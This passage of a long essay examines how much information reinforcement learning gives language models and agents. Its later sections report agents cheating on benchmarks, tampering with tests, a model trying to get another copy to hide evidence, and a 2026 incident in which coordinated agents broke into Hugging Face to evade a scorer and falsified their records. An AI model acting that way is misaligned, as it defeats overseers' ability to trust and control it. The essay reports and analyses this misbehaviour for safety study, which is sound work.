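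### Training with very few adjustable numbers

Schulman and his colleagues reasoned that if reinforcement learning provides so little information, a model should not need many adjustable weights to store it. They tested this with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original network and trains a small addition to it. Each large table of weights W becomes

W′ = W + γBA

where B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. At the smallest setting, rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers.

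"LoRA Without Regret" describes training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run provided at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Rank-1 LoRA has about three million adjustable numbers for this model, far more than it needs to store that much information. As expected, it reached the same accuracy as training all eight billion weights. The result held for a different model on a larger and harder set of problems. In supervised training, where the model learns to predict example text, low-rank LoRA fell behind full training once the dataset outgrew its capacity. The paper also predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but does not test this.

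*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It computes the strongest existing directions in each table of weights and mixes them using fixed random patterns. Training sets only how much of each pattern to add, and many tables share the same settings. In the extreme case, training adjusts only a handful of numbers for the entire network.

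Reinforcement learning with 13 trainable parameters, stored in 26 bytes, raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 trainable parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, not much more than the 133 bits in Dawkins's line of Shakespeare. The run made 90,000 attempts, so its rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the update could store at most 208 of them. The knowledge the model needed for arithmetic and word problems must already have been in its weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mainly have changed the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

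The headline gain of 15 points may be inflated, though. The paper gives the untrained model 76% in one place, but a table elsewhere lists it at 88.2%, and at 91.8% after a 13-parameter run on harder problems, a gain of under four points. The same table gives 76.0% for a smaller Qwen model. The evidence for the method is stronger on harder tests. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model scored 40.3, the 13-parameter version 50.1 and the fully trained version 55.2, so training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the untrained and fully trained scores come from another team's paper.

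Training only a few parameters also has limits. On the 2024 AIME, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics scored 13.3% before training, 30.0% after training 100,352 parameters and 40.0% after training all of them. The last difference is only three problems, because the contest has 30, but the fully trained version also had the best average across all six benchmarks. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to get the same result, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining text included similar problems. All of the tests were in mathematics.

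The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with few trainable parameters often gives poor results because the reward is sparse. It therefore trains a full-size teacher model first and distils the result into a TinyLoRA update of a few kilobytes. This suggests that a small update may be able to store what reinforcement learning finds, even in cases where training only that update would not have found it.

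### Few bits, but aimed at the task

The most convincing answer to the puzzle is that reinforcement learning provides very few bits, but almost all of them concern the task, and that pretraining has already supplied the rest of the information the model needs. The three bits a model gets from a token of text are mostly unrelated to the task, such as whether an author chose "big" or "large". A reward indicates only whether the solution worked, which is what the developers want to know.

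Morris and colleagues give a similar explanation for why supervised training did worse with 13 parameters. A written solution doesn't show which parts led to the answer, so the model has to learn the wording along with the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many wordings. Wording unrelated to success appears in right and wrong solutions alike, so its effects cancel out, while the effects of useful steps accumulate.

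Akgül and colleagues trained a small Qwen model only on its own correct solutions, and its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 29.8% to 39.8%. When they also trained it to avoid choices that had led to wrong answers, the score reached 50.2%. The first version had plenty of text to learn from, but it had no wrong answers to contrast with the correct ones.

Ord would probably accept much of this, since he noted that the value of information depends on what it is about. His upper limits still matter for what reinforcement learning can do alone. A network with random weights that had to produce a three-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 would succeed about once in 10^15 attempts, and until then its groups of attempts would contain only failures. Pretraining avoids this by making correct answers common enough to reinforce. Records of agents at work, like those used in K2-Horizon's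 later training, do the same for harder tasks.

Whether this counts as strong pressure depends on the baseline. The base model behind R1-Zero got about one in six AIME attempts right. If every problem were equally hard, selecting only its correct solutions would take log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits per problem. Real problems vary in difficulty, and one that the model solves once in a thousand tries needs about ten bits. Both figures are tiny compared with the selection that produced the base model, since the estimate for even a toy network was a billion bits. Yudkowsky's thesis concerns an agent's whole history, so a reasoning model counts as strongly and generally optimized even if its last stage of training applied little pressure.

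### Does RL select abilities or extend them?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it use its existing abilities more reliably. A common test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to Akgül and colleagues, Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning improves pass@1, but that the base model overtakes the trained one when k is large enough. This suggests that the base model could already solve the problems and that reinforcement learning made it try the right approach sooner. That would also explain why clever sampling can recover some of the gain without training.

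However, pass@k can overstate a base model's reasoning ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses per problem would include the correct answer for about 63% of problems.

Akgül and colleagues looked at individual tokens instead. They had a base model write a solution and checked which token the trained version ranked highest at each position. The two models' top choices differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain about the next token, and the trained version's top choice was typically the base model's second. The paper states that the trained version's top choice was always among the base model's top five, but its table shows exceptions at up to 0.12% of positions.

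They then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and the base model's accuracy rose to match the trained model's exactly. Because both models always took their most likely token, this procedure just reproduces the trained model's own solution, so the match is weaker evidence than it sounds. The control is more informative. When they substituted random alternatives, accuracy did not improve, so the few changed tokens do matter.

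If the correction is this simple, a cheaper method might produce it. Akgül and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each of 150 problems and kept 50 that the model solved only some of the time. They then trained a small addition to the network, but only at tokens where the base model was unsure. For a Qwen model with seven billion weights, this cost about $5 and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 35.1 to 47.2. Two public reinforcement learning runs from the same base model scored 41.0 and 48.5, and they estimate that these runs cost $600 and $6,300.

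The researchers call their method free of reinforcement learning, but that depends on the definition. It still samples attempts, rewards correct ones and penalizes wrong ones, though only in a single round. The public runs may also be better than the comparison suggests. Akgül and colleagues measured 18.8% on the 2024 AIME for a public run that started from the Qwen model specialized in mathematics. Morris and colleagues list what appears to be the same run at 40.0%, a figure taken from its makers' paper. The untrained model also scored lower in Akgül's tests, at 9.2% instead of 13.3%, so testing conditions may explain some of the gap. Even so, an average gain of 12 points for $5 is good evidence that many reinforcement learning runs apply far more selection than they need.

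The changes to the weights support the same conclusion. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of the same model after reinforcement learning. They kept only the rank-1 part of each difference and scaled it up to the size of the full difference. Adding this to the base model gave about 99% of the trained model's accuracy. That figure is a ratio of accuracies, not the share of the improvement recovered, so if training takes a model from 60% to 80%, the base model already has 75% of the final accuracy. The researchers did not find this pattern in supervised training or distillation, which changed the weights ten to a hundred times as much.

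Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, reports that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, but that the changes have nearly full rank. The two findings can both be true, since a change can have many tiny components and still get most of its effect from one. However, the paper misnames GRPO, and its numbers need confirmation.

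In a small study, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained language models with up to 1.5 billion weights to play tic-tac-toe and examined their internal representations. After reinforcement learning, the models chose the best move 27% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and setting, up from at most 8%. But their internal representations mainly came to emphasize facts stated in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed. When Nagar and Tan rotated or reflected a board, the models picked the corresponding move little more than half the time.

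Short runs on mathematics, then, probably mostly select behaviour the base model already has, but selection could still produce something new. Suppose a solution depends on 50 choices, and the base model would make each of them correctly one time in four. Every choice is familiar, but the base model would write that whole sequence only about once in 10^30 attempts. Its chance of solving the problem may be higher, because other sequences might also lead to the answer. Dawkins's random typist was in a similar position, with every letter of the line available from the beginning but almost no chance of typing the whole line.

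Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how rare a behaviour can be before reinforcement learning misses it. They wrote all the training text, which consisted of nine million simple games in which a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best choice is to switch to the hammer, and the researchers controlled how often the text showed this switch.

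When the text showed the switch in one of every 23 such decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned it. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. Training made the switch even less likely in those runs, because the key kept earning rewards. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, so the earlier failures were not proof that reinforcement learning can't discover rare behaviour.

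The outcome depended on how many groups contained at least one attempt that switched and won. If a single attempt does this with probability q, a group of N attempts contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, and adding this up over all groups gives the expected number of successful groups. A run had a one in ten chance of learning the switch with 10 successful groups, an even chance with about 35, and a nine in ten chance with 80. For example, 102,400 attempts in groups of 16 make 6,400 groups. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, about 100 groups will contain a success and the run will very probably learn the switch. If one in 10,000 succeeds, only about 10 groups will contain a success and the run probably won't learn it.

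In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for either all nine tested obstacles or none of them. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet it became 93 percentage points more likely to switch tools there. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures. The models had at most 85 million weights and the world was artificial, so the figure of 35 won't apply to large models. The principle probably still applies, because any method that learns by comparing attempts needs some of them to succeed.

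This resolves much of the dispute. Reinforcement learning starts from what the base model occasionally does, so a short run will look as if it only selects among existing behaviours. As training makes one skill common, attempts that combine it with other skills become common enough for some to succeed, so a long run can reach behaviour that the base model would almost never have produced.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, give evidence that this can go on for some time. They generated logic puzzles in which the model gets a list of facts and rules and must pick which of four conclusions follows from them. They controlled the depth of the proof, meaning the number of inference steps needed to reach the conclusion. Qwen models with four billion weights kept learning as the puzzles got deeper, and training on deeper proofs extended the range they could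 solve. But even the models trained on the deepest proofs fell to chance at about three times their training depth.

The study did not report how often the untrained model would solve the deep puzzles given thousands of attempts, so it can't show that the model lacked the ability before training. But training did raise first-try accuracy to 90% on puzzles much deeper than the simplest ones.

### Depth without breadth

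Ord suggested that reinforcement learning makes a system very good at the tasks it practises and does little for anything else, which would explain how reasoning models could succeed despite his tiny information estimates. DeepMind's programs for Atari video games played far better than people, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. The company also had an agent that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. By contrast, pretraining text covered thousands of other subjects for every one the developers had in mind, and the public kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that nobody at OpenAI had known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, though he offers this as a hypothesis.

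The logic puzzles are a partial counterexample to Ord's claim. Wang and colleagues tested their models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning that were not used in training. The average score rose from 49.4% to 60.1% after training on the richest puzzles, which combined "and", "or", "not" and "for all". When the puzzles used only "if-then" rules, the score levelled off at about 52%. So practice on one type of task can help with others, and more varied practice helps more. But careful step-by-step reasoning helps on all eight benchmarks, and Ord's claim is mainly about less closely related subjects, such as fashion advice or the politics of the Ming dynasty.

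Pretraining may not generalize any further than reinforcement learning does. A pretrained model knows about the Ming dynasty because it read about the Ming dynasty, and its breadth may come almost entirely from the breadth of the text. If so, developers could make reinforcement learning broad too by rewarding success at thousands of different tasks. But they would have to build each kind of task and find a reliable way to score it, whereas in pretraining the text already contains the next token to score each prediction against. Developers started with mathematics and programming largely because a program can check the answers.

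For Yudkowsky's claim, this means that strong pressure and general pressure can come from different stages of training. Pretraining covers an enormous range of skills, and a much narrower stage of reinforcement learning then strengthens a few of them. The finished model keeps most of its breadth, even though the second stage didn't reward it. Today's reasoning models, for example, can still write letters and translate.

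### The growing bill

DeepSeek used about 2.8 million processor-hours to train R1-Zero's base model and about 100,000 for its reinforcement learning, less than 4% as much. The proportion has since grown. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the company said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining.

Even if pretraining and reinforcement learning used equal amounts of computing, almost all of the information would still come from pretraining. On Ord's figures, reinforcement learning on 10,000-token solutions provides at most 1/30,000 as much information as pretraining on the same number of tokens.

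Returns also seem to diminish within the reinforcement learning stage. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues found in 2025 that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as computing increases, rising quickly and then levelling off. The public runs in Akgül and colleagues' comparison fit that pattern. For a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, a run that cost an estimated $5,700 raised the average score from 35.3 to 40.9, and one that cost about $103,000 reached 43.6. Besides the 18-fold difference in cost, the runs used different methods and data.

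A levelling curve on a fixed set of problems may mean only that the model has run out of problems to learn from. Wang and colleagues avoided this by making the puzzles harder and counting how many training steps it took to reach 90% accuracy. The number of steps T grew with the depth of the proof D according to a power law:

T ∝ D^γ

For puzzles with only "if-then" rules, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of training steps. For the richest puzzles, γ was 2.60, and doubling the depth took about six times as many. The power law fitted better than an exponential curve, under which deep reasoning would quickly have required an impractical amount of training. If training had depended on the untrained model producing a complete proof by chance, the number of training steps would probably have grown exponentially with depth, because each extra proof step is another chance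 for error.

The order of the problems also affected how fast the number of training steps grew with proof depth. In puzzles that added "and" to the "if-then" rules, γ was 2.36 when the model saw only proofs of the full depth, 1.70 when it saw a mixture of depths, and 1.33 when the depth increased gradually during training. Easier proofs gave the model successes to learn from, much as partial credit did for Dawkins's program. These exponents leave out some of the computation, because they measure only training steps and a deeper proof usually takes more tokens to write.

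## Training agents on long tasks

A reasoning model receives a problem, writes a solution and stops. An agent also takes actions, such as searching the web, running a program or editing a file. It reads each result and chooses its next action, sometimes for hours. Software called a harness carries out the model's commands and adds the results to the text the model reads. The model still produces one token at a time, so developers can train it for this work with the methods they already use for prediction and reasoning.

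*K2-Horizon* describes the training of its largest model, which has about 375 billion weights. The team added records of agents at work to the training text. During the same period, it raised the amount of text the model could take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000, because an agent on a long task has a lot to keep track of. The team then trained five copies of the model by reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of work, and merged them into one. Finally, it trained the merged model to imitate 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

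### Simulated workplaces

The five copies practised office work, business software, web search, reasoning problems and following instructions. For office work, the agent received documents in a sandbox, an isolated workspace, and ran code to produce the required files. A separate language model graded these files against criteria for that task. For business software, the agent worked on a copy of a real database, and in some tasks another language model played the customer, answering questions and supplying details. For web search, the agent had to combine information from several sources and earned a reward if its answer matched the known one.

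The update compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task, as DeepSeek's did. Each step of the office-work training used 32 attempts at each of 64 tasks, or 2,048 in all. If an attempt has advantage A and the agent wrote n tokens in it, the update weights each of those tokens in proportion to A/n. Dividing by n stops a very long attempt from outweighing a short one. The update skips tokens that came from tools or simulated customers, because the agent didn't choose them. The team also subtracted points for invalid commands, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

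Long attempts make the shortage of information worse. The web search training ran for 40 steps of 2,048 attempts, which averaged more than 50,000 tokens each. Each attempt was graded right or wrong, which gives at most one bit, so the whole run provided at most about 82,000 bits, or ten kilobytes. Grades for office work can provide more information per attempt, because files that meet most of the criteria score higher than files that meet a few.

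### What the training changed

| | Office work | Business software | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task score | 69.3% → 80.3% | 47.3% → 53.0% | 55.4% → 61.8% |
| Attempts with an invalid command | 32.2% → 0.10% | almost none throughout | 28.6% → 0.73% |
| Tokens per attempt | 27,100 → 35,900 | 10,700 → 18,300 | 53,700 → 62,000 |

The office-work copy learned to avoid invalid commands almost entirely within the first 30 steps. Its score, including penalties, rose by 21 points, but about half of that gain came from losing fewer points for invalid commands rather than from doing the tasks better. Its attempts grew longer while the number of turns fell from 20 to 14, so it did more in each turn.

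The team also tracked pass@k, the share of tasks completed at least once in k tries, to see whether training extended the range of tasks that the office-work copy could do. The share rose from 73.3% to 89.3% for one try and from 90.7% to 98.1% for 32 tries. So a little over half of the 16-point gain on a single try came from more reliable performance on tasks it could already do sometimes, and the rest accompanied a rise in the share of tasks it completed at all. But with only 32 tries, a task that the original model would complete once in a thousand tries would usually be counted as one it couldn't do. An attempt counted as a success if its grade was above 0.5, and the tasks were the ones used for training.

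The evidence for the search copy is much weaker. The averages leave out attempts that ran past the length limit, which by the end made up 22% of search attempts. If those count as failures, the copy's score went from 47.6% to 47.9%, which is no real improvement. The team warns that the growth in length may be partly an artefact as well, because long attempts finish later and so end up in later batches.

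The training stages before reinforcement learning had already produced an agent that succeeded at office-work tasks nearly three times in four. Relative to that agent, keeping only the successful attempts amounts to less than half a bit of selection per task.

### Agents trained by imitation alone

Two smaller models in the same family, with about 32 and 36 billion weights, were trained without reinforcement learning, going straight from next-token training to imitating demonstrations. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, they scored 62.6% and 58.6%. The 375-billion-weight model scored 37.8% before reinforcement learning, 46.1% after it, and 70.2% after imitating demonstrations.

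This comparison favors imitation, because the demonstrations included agents working in the same harness that the benchmark uses, while the reinforcement learning included no terminal tasks of this kind. Some of the improvement came from learning the required reply format, but the model also learned how to handle obstacles. Before reinforcement learning, it spent five or more turns in a row trying to interrupt or close whatever was running in 12.9% of attempts. Reinforcement learning barely reduced this, to 11.6%, and imitation brought it below 1%. The agents in the demonstrations usually waited when nothing on the screen had changed, and the model learned to do the same.

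The demonstrations came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which other companies had built, probably with a lot of reinforcement learning. For most of this stage, the team kept even the failed attempts. Like the small models that imitated R1, these agents therefore inherited the effects of selection that their teachers had already gone through.

### Whether long tasks require wanting

Soares argued in 2023 that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things go together, which implies that training like this will produce systems that want things. He reasons that long plans can't be fully worked out in advance. A chess program can't settle all its moves before the game begins, because if the opponent has 30 possible replies at each turn, a plan for 40 turns has to cover about 10^59 sequences. Scientific research is even harder to plan, because a surprising result may call for new concepts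 as well as a different next step. Reaching a distant result therefore requires a process that keeps taking in what has happened and working out what to do about it. Soares calls this steering past obstacles "wanting". He and Yudkowsky developed the argument in their 2025 book, adding that training will tend to produce wants that nobody chose.

One commenter suggested asking a system at each point which action would best serve the goal, so that it only answers questions. Soares had already considered this and argued that the person would be carrying out steps that made sense only to the system, and that calling the system an oracle would not make it safer.

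Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that none of this produces the kind of wanting that should worry anyone. Language models in 2023 could already propose ways to reach a goal and suggest others when obstacles came up, but the goal came from the prompt, so users could change it by asking for something else. The usual arguments about AI risk assume that people can't control what a system wants or test for it, and Christiano thought Soares was conflating that kind of wanting with pursuing a goal given in a prompt. The problem he expected instead was that a system that earns high reward in many settings would likely want reward itself, or something that consistently went along with reward in training.

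"Wanting" can mean three things here. An agent is persistent if it keeps working toward the result of its current task when something blocks it. It has a stable goal of its own if it pursues the same end whatever task it receives. It has an unintended goal if it pursues something that neither its developers nor its users asked for.

Long tasks select for persistence, and Soares seems right that an agent without it would fail at most of them. Long tasks are a much weaker reason to expect a stable goal. Training sets contain thousands of tasks with different ends, and an agent that always pursued the same end would do badly at nearly all of them. The exception is an agent that always pursues a high score, because that works in every task. Broad training therefore works against most fixed goals but not against score-seeking, which is an unintended goal whenever getting a high score differs from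 doing the task as intended.

Another commenter in the 2023 discussion pointed out that people had built most of the goal-directedness of language model agents by hand, in prompts and harnesses they could read. The commenter added that this reassurance would disappear if most of an agent's ability came to depend on reinforcement learning. K2-Horizon hasn't reached that point, because so much of its skill came from imitation. OpenAI publishes too little about its training for outsiders to judge how much of its agents' ability comes from each method.

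### When the score and the task come apart

Reward hacking occurs when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended. The K2-Horizon team accidentally made this possible when a configuration mistake initially gave agents access to the team's private files, where they could find solutions to their tasks. An outcome reward gives a copied solution the same score as one the agent worked out itself.

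The team also had another language model review the finished agent's attempts at Terminal-Bench. Out of 712 attempts, 500 passed, and the reviewer judged that 24 of those had relied on leaked answers or on tampering with the tests. Counting them as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. In one case, the agent accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, then searched for the answer online. Soares described this kind of persistence, most of which looks helpful until the agent runs out of legitimate options. The review covered only passing attempts, so it missed any cheating in failed attempts.

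Cheating was a much bigger problem for METR (2026) when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. The estimate depends almost entirely on what to do about that:

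| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Judging from other benchmarks and the general trend, METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's figures for its own agents are another reason to be cautious about the longer estimates. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one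 human intervention.

The cheating supports Christiano's prediction more than the idea of a stable private goal, because it raises the score on the task at hand. But it doesn't prove that the model wants reward. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, which suggests that some models misjudge what the task allows.

Training on cheating can affect other behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers studied two OpenAI models. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial examples of code that cheated its tests, and examined a version of o3-mini that reward-hacked. They looked for lying about tool use, inventing impossible facts and sabotaging oversight. The reward-hacking o3-mini sabotaged oversight more than before, while a comparison version did so less. GPT-4o learned to cheat by imitating examples, so that experiment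 shows that cheating can spread to other behaviour once a model has learned it, but not how often ordinary reinforcement learning would produce cheating.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this much cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Incidents that OpenAI reported already hinted at this, with GPT-5.6 Sol trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

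### The July 2026 incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. In July, during a test of computer security skills, agents running one of these models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the evolution estimate in 2020, was one of the investigators and gave her own view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

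About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attackers were looking for information about how an automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had got their answers in the intended way, and they wanted to get around it. Cotra had assumed that they were trying to steal the answers, but they could already work those out by cheating. The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

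This fits score-seeking very well, and far better than a simple explanation such as "the agents wanted to solve the problem". But purely selfish score-seeking doesn't explain why some agents agreed to risk failing their own task so that the others could learn something, or why several ended their own attempts early. OpenAI lets models delegate work to other agents in a fraction of its training and evaluation attempts, which may have taught them to treat a group's success as their own. They may also have picked up teamwork from human writing, but nobody has established which explanation is right.

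The agents' projects also lasted longer than any one agent's attempt, because new agents could read the messages and continue the work. So a group can pursue a goal for days even if no member has a goal that outlasts its own task. This makes Christiano's objection less reassuring than it seems. Users can change what one agent pursues by changing its prompt, but the prompt isn't the only source of instructions for an agent that takes direction from hundreds of others.

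Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She worries that agents will soon be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company and draw newer models into it. To do that, agents would need a goal that lasts beyond the end of the test, but the July agents were all working on the same kind of test with the same scorer. The incident is strong evidence that the agents were persistent and had an unintended goal, but weaker evidence that agents have stable goals of their own.

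It is also uncertain how much of this came from reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

### The pauses and what followed

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that it restarted the run on 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products did too.

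In September, another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. By then, OpenAI had directed teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems and had fixed the flaws they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

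OpenAI used these pauses to strengthen the safeguards around the training, not to try doing without it. The company isolated its sandboxes more strictly and extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. It also began applying its alignment training at more stages, with rewards that better discourage exploits and dishonesty, which subjected more of the models' behaviour to optimization pressure.

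Penalizing cheating during training may well reduce it, but could also select for cheating that the rewards fail to catch, which worried METR. METR credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, because penalizing a model for admitting a plan can train it to stop writing the plan down. Training agents on shorter-range rewards might avoid some of these problems, but could also make the agents less capable.

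### How broad the practice is

K2-Horizon's simulated workplaces apply optimization pressure across many tasks, from filling in spreadsheets to dealing with customers. The team also varied the tool names and the wording of instructions in its search and office-work training, so that agents couldn't rely on one familiar setup. But every task had to run on a computer and produce a result that a program or another language model could score.

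In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that this kind of training can ever produce general ability. He argues that AI systems get good at what they practise, and that developers have to build the practice one piece at a time. He cites an account by Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, of an engineer spending a week on an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. If ability spread easily from one task to another, he says, nobody would need to do this.

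Reed disputes the idea that AI systems will quickly become superhuman at everything once they can do AI research, because he thinks they would have nothing to practise on. Programming is unusual because the text people leave behind is the work itself. For most jobs the internet contains advice and commentary, and learning from those is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. More efficient learning wouldn't help where there are no data to learn from. Simulations wouldn't help either, because they would have to predict how customers and voters will react, and often nobody knows that in advance. A research system confined to a data centre would therefore keep improving on its own tests and treat those gains as general progress. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming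 benchmark.

*K2-Horizon* offers some evidence on both sides. Reinforcement learning raised the model's Terminal-Bench score by eight points without practice on terminal tasks. The merged model also scored 68.1% on a web search benchmark, compared with 62.5% for the copy that had specialized in search, so practice at other work seems to have helped. But the merged model lost some of the gain on a benchmark of banking tasks, and the large improvement on terminal tasks came only from demonstrations of that kind of work. The team also generated 5,600 tasks with an automated pipeline, which is much cheaper than using a week of an engineer's time for each one, but all of them are office tasks.

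Reed is probably right that a system could not learn to run a political campaign inside a sealed data centre. He is less convincing when he doubts that researchers could develop a good method for learning on the job without a wide range of real problems to test it on. They could test it on unfamiliar games, old scientific data and software the system has never seen. Reed warns that his claims are bombastic and often flippant.

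If he is right, general ability needs general practice, and that practice has to come from the outside world. This would support the "general" half of Yudkowsky's thesis for any system that is good at everything. But the thesis is about agents powerful enough to affect humanity's future, and they might not need such wide ability. Practice is easiest to supply and score in programming, computer security and AI research, and an agent far better than people at those three could do a great deal of damage even if it judged drone designs poorly.

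## Searching at run time instead of training

Practice tasks for agents are expensive to build, so developers have good reason to get more out of a model they have already trained. Without changing its weights, they can give it better prompts, a memory and tools, or have it write many candidate answers and keep the best. If someone turned a modestly trained model into a powerful agent this way, and the additions took little selection, that would seriously weaken the accessible-route argument.

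### Drawing many answers

The simplest run-time search draws several answers and keeps one that passes a test. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave 120 AIME problems to a Qwen base model with four billion weights and to a version trained with reinforcement learning. On a single try, the base model solved 10.0% of them and the trained version 19.3%. With 16 tries per problem, the base model solved 30.0% at least once, so with a perfect checker it would have beaten a single try by the trained version. The trained version reached 40.0% with 16 tries.

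Contest problems have such checkers because somebody has published the answers, but most new problems don't. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed power sampling, which needs no checker because it favours answers that already have a high probability under the base model. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually the fourth, and draws from the resulting distribution. With the fourth power, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

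Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model favour likely tokens, differs from power sampling because it works on one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. Low temperature favours the second opening, because its total probability is 0.6. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete solution to a power, here 4, before adding them up. The first opening then gets 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, and the second gets 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, or about 0.016, so power sampling favours the first, which leads to the most likely complete solution.

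Nobody can list every possible answer to calculate these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random point in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software compares the probabilities of the two versions. It tends to keep the likelier one, but sometimes keeps the other so that it doesn't get stuck.
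4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

With N rewrites per block, blocks of B tokens and an answer of T tokens, this method generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, averaged 679 tokens, which gives a multiple of 8.84. The multiple grows with answer length, so a 10,000-token solution would take about 130 times as many tokens with the same N and B. Users would pay for the extra tokens in every answer, whereas developers pay for training once. Akgül and colleagues raised a Qwen model's average score by 12 points with a small training run that cost about $5, so a little training may often be cheaper.

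These are some of the results, as percentages of problems solved on a single try. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Test and model | Ordinary sampling | Lower temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Karan and Du) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Karan and Du) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B (Zhang and colleagues) | not given | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
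| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B (Zhang and colleagues) | not given | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B (Zhang and colleagues) | not given | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

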